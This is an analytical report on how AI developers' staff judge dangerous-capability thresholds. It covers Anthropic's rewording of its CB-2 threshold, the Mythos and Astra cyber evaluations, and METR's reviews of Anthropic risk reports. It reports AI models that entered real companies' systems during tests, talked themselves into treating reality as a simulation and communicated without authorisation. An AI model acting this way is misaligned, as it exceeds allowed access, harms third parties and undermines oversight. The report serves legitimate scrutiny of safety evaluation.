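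Anthropic's rewording of CB-2 took effect on 26 May 2026 and attracted wider attention in August, when the company's second risk report applied it. Anthropic's policy from April and Anthropic's policy from July differ in several respects:

| | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | "significantly help" people make and use novel weapons | "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise |
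| Whom it helps | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| How far the help must go | Making or obtaining weapons and using them | Everything from design to use that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists |
| Scale of possible harm | "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
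| Point of comparison | None stated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

Most of these changes make the threshold harder to reach. A model that halves the time a specialist needs has significantly helped the specialist without replacing them. However, the new wording lowers the required scale of harm, so it covers a weapon that could cause another COVID-19, which the old wording would not have. Fixing the comparison at 2023 also prevents a developer from arguing that its model adds little to other recent AI.

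The August report shows why the wording matters. According to The Next Web, Anthropic reported that its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors, yet do not meet the new threshold. That concession sounds much like the old threshold. The models may still have fallen short of the old threshold, because it also required weapons far more destructive than COVID-19, and the models might help only with less destructive ones. But Anthropic would have needed a different argument to find that the old threshold was "not crossed."

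Anthropic announced Mythos 5 on 9 June, two weeks after the new wording took effect, and concluded that the model did not reach CB-2, though it admitted that this decision was much less clear than earlier ones. Because the threshold changed just before a close decision, outsiders will wonder whether one led to the other. Anthropic said it changed the wording to track the threat more closely. That may well be true, since a world-class specialist is a plausible bottleneck for a novel weapon, and "significantly help" is vague enough that it could arguably cover a good search engine.

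The case for a financial motive is also weaker because a finding of "crossed" need not have stopped a release. Under both wordings, Anthropic's own plan for a model at CB-2 is to extend its existing protections to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers. The plan does not include a pause. The policy also recommends much stronger security across the industry at that level, but Anthropic says it can't promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations on its own. A finding of "crossed" would still have been embarrassing if the company's security fell short of what it recommends.

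Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, called the new wording a reasonable description of the main danger but worried that it left out others. For example, a model that matches no leading specialist might still enable five competent scientists to do together what none could do alone. He argued that companies should keep to a threshold even if they later think it was badly written, and should need strong reasons to loosen one just as a model approaches it.

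Rewriting a threshold is not employer-aligned judgment as defined here. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them, so the new wording doesn't show how staff biologists read the evidence. Asking staff and outside experts to judge Mythos 5 under both wordings would separate the effect of the definition from any bias in the experts. If both groups answered "crossed" under the old wording and "not crossed" under the new one, the definition would explain the finding, whereas any disagreement between the groups under the same wording would come from the experts.

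### The evidence on the Mythos models

As the models got better at factual questions, the case for "not crossed" came to depend on subtler weaknesses. Anthropic's main argument for the Mythos models is that they lack a leading specialist's strategic judgment and original ideas. Zvi wrote that the evidence for Mythos 5 seemed to show substantial uplift, and that Anthropic had shifted its standard by relying so heavily on ideas and judgment. He pointed out that an attacker may already have a sound strategy and lack only one piece of technical knowledge, which a single conversation could supply.

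Judgment and originality are also hard to grade. An expert can check whether a model gave the right temperature for a reaction, but two honest experts may disagree about whether its research plan was wise. If release pressure affects Anthropic's biologists, the forensic experiment suggests it should show up in subjective grades like these.

Very few people make these assessments. The expert tests behind the finding on Mythos 5.1 may have involved fewer than ten specialists, and only three gave feedback on its help with chemical weapons. If a third of all qualified chemists would say that the model met the threshold, a randomly chosen panel of three would include none of them about 30% of the time ((2/3)³ ≈ 0.30). The panel's members could then sincerely agree that the model did not meet the threshold, even though many others in their field would say it did.

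Anthropic may also have given Mythos 5.1 too few tokens to show its full ability on one automated task, which involved modelling and designing RNA sequences. People could spend two to three hours on the task. The model had two hours of tool use, a powerful processor and one million tokens, the small chunks of text that AI models read and write. At the public price of a closely related model, those tokens cost about $50, while three hours of work by a scientist with the right skills would cost several hundred dollars. An attacker would readily spend more than $50, and models often do better on hard problems with a larger budget. Anthropic could settle the question by running the task again with ten times as many tokens.

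Anthropic let outside organisations examine a nearly finished version of Mythos 5.1 for some other dangers, such as AI systems acting on their own. It disclosed no such examination for chemical and biological weapons, even though that finding depended on subjective grades. Outsiders who read the published evidence still agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2. Their agreement makes a gross error less likely, but they saw only what Anthropic published, and any bias in the employer's favour may already have shaped the experts' grades in that evidence.

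SecureBio has proposed a fuller arrangement in a report on one of Anthropic's risk reports. An outside assessor would receive all the unpublished data behind a finding, ask the company follow-up questions and publish its own conclusion. This would come much closer to comparing how staff and outside experts judge the same evidence.

Anthropic's estimate of the overall danger from novel weapons shows how much a risk estimate can depend on a few opinions. According to Zvi, the company put the chance that each capable group attempts such a weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that a finished weapon is used at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade for one group. For ten such groups, the range would be 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, which matches the lowest and highest overall figures Zvi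 reports.

Zvi thought some of these inputs were far too low. States have often pursued terrible weapons when they expected to succeed, and pathogens have escaped from laboratories by accident. Changing only the chance of an attempt from 10% to 50% would raise the highest estimate from 1 in 50 to 1 in 10. Zvi isn't a biologist, but his doubts concern history and politics as much as science. A virologist at Anthropic has no special knowledge of how often governments start secret weapons programmes, so an outside historian might better judge the chance of an attempt.

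Despite these objections, Zvi accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the biological risk was low but not negligible for now. He noted that the company had imposed very strict classifiers on biological questions even though it found that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2. The safeguards were stricter than the formal finding implied, which makes the determinations less useful as evidence of leniency. A staff expert who believes that the classifiers will block dangerous requests anyway has less reason to argue for "crossed", but also less to lose by doing so.

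In November 2026, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. Zvi again agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

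## Cybersecurity determinations: when the suspicion is overstatement

Security specialists, unlike biologists, can safely test the complete attack they are warning about. If a model's attack on a browser works, the browser's maintainers can run it too and fix the flaw. This makes it hard for a staff expert to misstate, in either direction, whether the attack works.

Judging how much the attack matters still involves opinion. It matters less if the tester switched off a defence that real users have, or if an older model could have found the same flaw with the same time and money.

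Critics of the biology findings mostly thought that developers had underestimated the danger. In cybersecurity, the best-known accusation is that a developer exaggerated the danger to get attention.

### What Anthropic's staff found in Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, largely because of its hacking ability. It instead gave access, through Project Glasswing, to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar models. Anthropic said in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction. The decision therefore did not depend on judging whether the evidence met the wording of a capability threshold.

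Hacking a program involves finding a flaw and then exploiting it, which means writing an attack that uses the flaw to do something the program should prevent. Exploitation worried Anthropic's staff most. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, by five of them (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), says that Mythos Preview could combine small weaknesses into complete attacks, and that this was one of the main reasons for the model's restricted release.

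In one test, staff gave Mythos Preview a set of known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and asked it to turn one into a working attack. It did so reliably, while the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two flaws, but it still did better than earlier models when staff removed them. The test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that contains an attack after it succeeds, so a success did not show that the model could break into a browser as people use it. Anthropic disclosed this omission, so outsiders can discount the scores accordingly.

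### The charge of exaggeration

Before Mythos existed, people already suspected Anthropic of profiting from fear. 404 Media reports that David Sacks, the White House's "AI and Crypto Czar", accused the company of using "fear-mongering" to get regulations that suited it. After Anthropic announced Mythos, Gary Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quoted a critic who said the announcement "smells overhyped" because Anthropic was describing a powerful model that others could not evaluate.

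In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin responded to critics who thought his coverage had been too alarmist, and put the odds that they were right at "50/50".

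Anthropic gave up sales by restricting the model, which is evidence that the restriction was not purely a publicity stunt. But the company said in May that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release. If that was true, a cautious company would have had to wait anyway, and the announcement made the delay look impressive.

### What outsiders could confirm

The UK government's AI Security Institute, whose staff do not work for Anthropic, ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles. No model had solved any at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview also attacked a simulated company network. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which would take a person about 20 hours. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. Opus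 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

Someone still has to interpret a success rate of 3 out of 10. An attacker with a 30% chance per attempt has about an 83% chance of getting in at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.7⁵). But a real company might notice the first failed attempt and block the rest. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

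In May the institute tested a newer version, which finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With only ten attempts per version, the rise from three to six could easily be luck. The newer version also finished a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

The fullest outside check of the charge of exaggeration is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026). Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

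Epoch AI also explained why some critics had seen no difference between these two models. Some had used results from an early version of Mythos Preview, which performed similarly to GPT-5.5. Others had relied on tests where both models scored near the maximum, so any gap between them would not show.

The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it, or 3.6 times the average, in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to Glasswing, so these organisations were also searching much harder. If they searched 3.6 times as hard and found proportionally more flaws, an older model could have produced the same rise.

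The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already searched their code with other AI tools, so it was a harder test for Mythos Preview. The model reported five problems, one of which was a real but minor vulnerability. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

Anthropic had described Mythos Preview as a "step-change" in both finding and exploiting flaws. Outsiders confirmed the claim about exploitation, which Anthropic's staff experts had also stressed. The claim about finding flaws was stronger than the public evidence supported. Schneier was therefore partly right, although his flat denial also went further than Epoch AI's evidence. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities "aren't just 'hype'" and that a wide release would probably have forced companies to fix flaws much faster.

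### Real flaws, disputed severity

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, then checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the results. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, later compared the model's ratings with those of the software's maintainers (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026).

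| Question | Who judged | Share answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| Is the flaw real? | Outside firms, and Anthropic in a few cases | 90.6% |
| Is it high or critical, as the model estimated? | The same | 62.4% |
| Is it high or critical? (later set of findings) | Claude | 91.5% |
| The same question about the same findings | The software's maintainers | 51.3% |

The model was usually right that a flaw existed but much less reliable about how serious it was. Given the forensic experiment, we would expect more disagreement about severity, which is the more subjective question. But an AI model made the original ratings, so the gap is not evidence of whether staff experts favour their employer. Maintainers may also prefer to think the flaws in their own code are minor.

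Garrity also questioned the first row. About five months into the project, Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 findings as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. He also found that totals in different parts of Anthropic's records did not match. A withdrawn finding isn't necessarily false, but Anthropic would need to explain these figures before anyone could rely on the 90.6%.

### OpenAI's first High finding

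OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that this coding model reached the threshold but could not rule it out. It was the first model to pass the cut-offs on all three of OpenAI's main cyber tests. OpenAI considered passing all three necessary for High but not sufficient, partly because its simulated networks lacked the defences of a hardened target.

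Staff who wanted a milder finding could have found evidence to support one. In later tests by the outside laboratory Irregular, Astra did not beat the older GPT-5.2 Thinking on any of three kinds of hacking challenge, and it solved none of the tasks in a harder test of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI does not state whether it paid Irregular. However, OpenAI had spent months preparing safeguards, so a finding of High was less of a burden than it would have been a year earlier.

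Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, without mentioning the doubt in the system card's finding. If this was an overstatement, it came from an executive and not from the experts.

### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

Within days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating its own safety framework, and therefore of breaking a new California law that requires large AI companies to follow the frameworks they publish (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The framework requires special safeguards against a High model acting deceptively or sabotaging research, and the group said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

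OpenAI replied that its wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability, citing indirect tests and "internal expert judgments", but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks independently. California's attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating.

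OpenAI's finding on autonomy looks weaker in light of its own system card, which says in the section on hacking that the model's results suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". This doesn't contradict the finding, because a model can improve without reaching the level that matters. However, OpenAI used two standards of proof for the same model. It applied the cyber safeguards, which it had already built, because it could not rule out the relevant hacking ability. It went without the safeguards against deception because the model had not demonstrated the relevant autonomy. If being unable to rule out an ability had been enough in both cases, OpenAI would have needed both sets of safeguards.

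This is one of the more likely cases of leniency, because internal experts made a subjective judgment that spared their employer an obligation. But the public critics were a watchdog group and a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, and nobody has reported how outside security specialists would have judged the same tests.

### From High to Critical

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had entered the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a cybersecurity test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and the other was a stronger, unreleased model. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, Nolan (2026) quotes three outsiders who thought the stronger model, or both, appeared to meet the definition of Critical. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about this.

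Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework put the models at Critical, but he saw how OpenAI could disagree. One route to Critical requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in this case were serious enough. That route also requires success against many hardened systems, which a single incident could hardly demonstrate. The critics have a stronger argument under the other route, which requires a model to carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given a general goal.

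OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model, according to Fortune (2026). Astra was the first model OpenAI designated Critical, so neither model in the July incident had received that rating. OpenAI has not published reasoning about the deactivated model that would let outsiders check whether the lack of a Critical rating was lenient.

OpenAI did slow development, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might be Critical. The company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned training run for longer and stopped any work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. Smaller training runs continued.

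In early August OpenAI had found only that it could not rule out Critical, so its partial pause did not clearly breach the framework, which calls for a halt at Critical. It restarted the large run on 28 August under the new requirements, four days before it announced the positive finding. OpenAI has not published enough about the order of these decisions to show whether the safeguards came first at every stage.

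The finding on Astra itself does not seem lenient. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI's staff worried that it might have seen the answers in training. So they built a new test from 20 newer flaws, and while working on it Astra found and exploited two previously unknown ones. OpenAI said it was reporting both to the software's maintainers, who can check whether they are real.

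It remained unclear what counts as "many" hardened systems. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, told reporters that Astra could develop attacks "across many well-protected systems", according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The expert-led attacks that OpenAI described involved one browser and one operating system. Its experts therefore resolved this doubt by rating the model as more dangerous, even though the finding brought delays and extra safeguards.

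### Anthropic's changing account of its incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests and found that its models had also entered real companies' systems. Anthropic's explanation changed over the next six weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Who gave the account | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Anthropic, in a public announcement | A misconfiguration had connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet |
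| August | Anthropic, in a letter to Congress | The misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did |
| 9 September | Anthropic, in a technical assessment | The models' behaviour was misaligned |

The three incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) all happened in tests that Irregular ran. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. Twenty-two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) asked on 10 August why the company had classed the incidents as operational failures rather than alignment failures, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. They noted that the classification seemed to rest on what the models had written about their own reasoning. Anthropic's own research had found that such text often leaves out what drives a model's behaviour.

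Representative Greg Casar (2026) called Anthropic's reply of 24 August insufficient. He quoted its description of one model, which had recognised that its action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, and then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes a letter to Congress, probably this reply, in which Anthropic said the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". He adds that the company later backed away from this claim.

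In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the assessment also covered a fourth incident, which the company's first search of 141,000 transcripts had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more incidents. It has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

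The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real systems, but not why they carried on after seeing signs that the systems were real. The August letter emphasised the cause that was less embarrassing for Anthropic. But the letter is poor evidence about staff experts, because a reply to Congress is a company's political and legal position, and neither Casar nor Mowshowitz identifies who drafted it. Anthropic's researchers may have believed the letter, objected to it or never seen it. They also had more evidence by September, so a sincere expert could have changed their mind. In October, Amodei conceded that the letter was one of several things that "could have been handled better".

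OpenAI's incident involved a different failure. Casar writes that, by OpenAI's own account, an internal team noticed the company's models communicating without authorisation in late May, but nobody escalated its significance. Like the Boeing representatives' failure to report the simulator test, this does not show that the staff judged the danger leniently.

### Which way the cases lean

OpenAI's finding on the autonomy of GPT-5.3-Codex fits leniency best, followed by its decision not to rate either model in the Hugging Face incident as Critical. In both cases, the graver finding would have given OpenAI an obligation that was expensive or awkward to meet. Anthropic's letter to Congress was also lenient, but only as a company statement.

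Altman's remark about GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's claim about finding flaws fit the suspicion of overstatement, since both were public claims about a new product that went further than the supporting evidence. The staff finding on exploitation fits neither suspicion, because outsiders reached much the same conclusion. The Astra finding may be slightly overstated if "many" implies more than OpenAI showed, but the attacks worked.

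This pattern suggests that companies may be more willing to describe a danger when doing so attracts attention than when it obliges them to act. The cases can't establish that, because most became public controversies only when someone suspected the company of slanting its account.

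## When outsiders review the same evidence as staff

Most of the disputed cybersecurity findings became public because somebody suspected a company of slanting its account. External reviews are less selective, because the developer submits its written case before anyone knows whether the outsiders will agree. The developer sometimes includes unpublished test results or internal criticism, and the outsiders then publish their own verdict. These reviews come closer than any other published record to measuring employer-aligned judgment, because two groups judge much the same evidence and only one works for the developer.

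Most published reviews concern neither biology nor hacking. METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments about misaligned behaviour and about automated research, in which AI does the work of scientists and engineers. In its review of Anthropic's first risk report, METR left out the sections on chemical and biological weapons and said it lacked expertise in weapons and cybersecurity. The reviews therefore show how one group of outsiders reads Anthropic's evidence. Outside virologists could disagree with Anthropic's virologists more or less than METR disagrees with Anthropic.

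### The first three reviews

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) considered whether the company's models might secretly tamper with the work of organisations that use them. It put the risk of a resulting catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. METR's next review, published in March 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had again rated the risk of sabotage very low but not negligible. The reviewers mainly disagreed with the company about the evidence for that rating, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

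The third review, in May 2026, dealt with automated research. Anthropic had judged in the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed but found that the evidence in the report did not establish this conclusion. With only that evidence, the reviewers would probably have disagreed. They accepted the conclusion because of METR's own tests of the model and because the public had used it for months without any credible report that it had automated an important field.

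METR judged whether each of five Anthropic claims was true, and separately judged the reasoning behind it. It agreed with four of the claims but found significant problems with the reasoning behind three of the five. It was uncertain about the remaining claim, that the risk must be low if the model cannot fully automate research. The reviewers pointed out that AI could run every experiment, write all the code and analyse the results while people still chose the direction. Research might then speed up dangerously without full automation.

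### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic relied on its staff survey because its automated tests were no longer reassuring. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on one set of research tasks, just above the 0.6 cut-off below which a score would have ruled out that the model matched an entry-level researcher. The person who designed the tasks had chosen that cut-off by judgment.

To make its group of 16 survey respondents more representative, Anthropic included people in infrastructure and maintenance roles and people from general research channels. Some respondents had used non-final versions of the model. The main question was whether there was a more than 50% chance that better tools and supporting software could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months.

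Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met this threshold. Participants said it couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself and lacked the knowledge of the organisation needed to set priorities. Their estimates of how much the model increased their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

Five of the 16 initially chose an option other than "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic messaged the five directly and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But it told METR that one of them had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering something else, and counted the missing answer as a "no".

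| Stage | "Unlikely" | Another answer | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| After the messages | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| As the risk report presented them | 16 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic had disclosed the disagreement in the model's system card, which mentioned the five initial answers. The reviewers originally treated the miscount in the risk report as a significant issue, but removed it from an updated version of their review because they expected Anthropic to correct the count.

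METR worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think the pressure was strong in this case, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Following up only with employees who gave worrying answers can distort the count even if nobody feels pressure. Suppose 5 of 16 employees think the model will meet the threshold, but one of them and two of the other 11 misread the question and tick the wrong box. The form then shows 6 employees answering "likely" and 10 answering "unlikely". If the company checks only the 6 "likely" answers, two people correct themselves and the count becomes 4 to 12. Nobody contacts the worried employee who ticked "unlikely" by mistake, so the final count of worried employees is one too low.

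The wording of the survey may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Its title mentioned ASL-4, Anthropic's next safety level, and respondents read at the start that the company would use their answers to help rule that level in or out. The main question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months, so anyone who did expect them had to reject the premise before answering.

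METR considered the framing a minor problem and the answer options a significant one, because the lowest probability anyone could choose was "less than 50%". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have ticked "unlikely", and Anthropic could have truthfully reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold. But an average forecast of 40% would be a very poor basis for calling the risk very low.

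The reviewers also listed the small sample as a minor issue. If a company picked 16 employees at random and all of them said no, up to about 17% of its staff could still believe the answer is yes (1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17, at 95% confidence). But even a survey of a thousand people with the same options would not have distinguished a forecast of 1% from one of 49%.

### Asking employees about their own model

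Employees have an advantage on this question because they know what an entry-level researcher at Anthropic does all day. Their reports that the model loses its way on vague, week-long tasks are useful evidence that an outsider would struggle to collect. Their forecast is weaker evidence. METR's randomised trials on how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it sceptical that people judge such effects accurately. It especially doubted that respondents who had spent little time with a model could say how much better it might perform with improved elicitation.

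These employees also knew that a worrying answer could help trigger a higher safety level for their own company. They may still have answered candidly, and the first responses of the five suggest that at least some did. But asking outsiders is the only way to detect a bias that all the staff share.

Staff do not always play down what their model can do. In February the median respondent felt about twice as productive. By November, Anthropic employees were informally reporting that internal models made them about 12 times as productive, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment of Anthropic, made a rough estimate from the company's overall rate of progress, which seemed to have doubled. Better algorithms are only one source of that progress, so they would have to improve two to three times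 as fast to double it. If labour and computing power matter equally in finding better algorithms, this would take the square of that increase, or four to nine times as much labour. She raised the estimate to about ten times because easy ideas run out sooner when research speeds up.

Cotra stresses that her figure is very uncertain. Still, it is close to what the staff reported, so their impressions may be more accurate than the February survey suggests. The staff may also have exaggerated, since a company about to sell shares has reason to welcome claims that its product makes people 12 times as productive.

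METR recommended that the survey let respondents enter any percentage, or at least choose an option such as "less than 1%". It also said Anthropic should ask more people, describe how long each had used the model and with what access, and use neutral wording. Finally, it recommended that Anthropic track measures that depend less on opinion, such as how efficiently its algorithms use computing power and how much it spends on research.

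Three other changes would help. The company could follow up with everyone, or with a random selection, so that corrections go in both directions. It could give a group of outside researchers the same access and questions. And because the main question has a deadline, it could check the forecasts three months later. If staff gave an average of 20% in each of five surveys and one of the five models met the threshold, that would be some evidence that staff were well calibrated. If four met it, the next reassuring survey would deserve little weight.

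### The reviews of October and November 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The argument in the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had eight main claims, one of which was that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

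Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

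Agreement for different reasons may not last. Two engineers might both think a bridge is safe, one because the steel is strong and the other because only bicycles use it, but they will disagree once lorries start using it. Likewise, a more capable model would remove the reviewers' main reason for agreeing with Anthropic, even if nothing else changed.

Unpublished evidence also moved the two automated-research and misalignment reviews in opposite directions. In May, material that Anthropic shared privately made the risk from automated research look lower to the reviewers. In October, examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report made the company's monitoring look weaker to Jurkovic and colleagues than the public evidence suggested. Knowing more about a model can therefore be a reason for more concern or less.

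In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But they thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to Cotra, crossing it requires progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause.

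Anthropic's public and private accounts of this speed-up differed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. The private version gave a central estimate of just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from one of the company's main indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

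Nobody can measure research progress precisely enough for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter. If the standard error were, for example, 0.2, there would be about a 44% chance that the true value was 2 or more. Someone with that belief could honestly write either "our best estimate is that we have not crossed it" or "we have plausibly crossed it".

Anthropic's private wording was much closer to the reviewers' view than its public wording was. The clearest gap in this case is therefore between Anthropic's private and public statements, which is poor evidence that its experts sincerely held a lenient view. It is also unclear which finding Anthropic would have preferred, since investors might pay more for a company whose research is accelerating.

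METR's reviewers saw extensive unpublished data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, so other outsiders can't check how the reviewers weighed it. In the same week, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra concluded from the public part of the assessment that Anthropic had already met it.

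The five reviews give these pairs of judgments:

| Date of review | Danger | Anthropic's conclusion | Reviewers' conclusion | Reviewers' view of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible | Low | Mostly clear and reasonably complete |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible | Main disagreement was not about the rating | Weaker if the model recognised tests |
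| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 | Very low | Very low | Inadequate without later outside evidence |
| October 2026 | Misaligned behaviour | Low | Low, as a best guess | Far from adequate to rule out misalignment |
| November 2026 | Automated research | Low, with the speed-up below two | Low, with the warning threshold plausibly crossed | "Roughly two" would have been more informative |

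### Why outsiders accepted ratings they thought unproven

The verdicts in the table show almost no sign of leniency. The reviewers never rejected Anthropic's overall rating, and their criticism was mostly about whether the company had shown enough to justify it. Even if every rating so far was correct, the weak support is a warning about future determinations, because a team that accepts thin evidence when the risk is low may do the same when the risk is high.

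The May review comes closest to a disagreement over the same evidence, because METR said it would probably have rejected "very low" based on the report alone. Later evidence explains why the two sides ended up agreeing, but not why Anthropic had been satisfied in February. The company's staff may have been too easily reassured, or they may have relied on things they knew but had left out of the report. The private material gives some support to the second explanation, since it moved the reviewers towards a lower estimate, but they still needed outside evidence before they could accept "very low".

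Outside reviewers could separate these explanations by recording an estimate three times: after reading the public report, after seeing the private material, and after considering what has happened since. If Anthropic's estimate is 1% and the reviewers' estimates are 10%, 2% and 1%, most of the initial gap came from information missing from the public report. If the reviewers stay at 10% after seeing the private material and change their estimate only at the third stage, they and the staff interpreted the same material differently.

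Staff and outside reviewers could also appear to disagree because they use different standards. In October 2025 the company called the risk very low and the reviewers called it low. They may have had different probabilities in mind, or they may have agreed on a probability, for example 1%, and described it differently.

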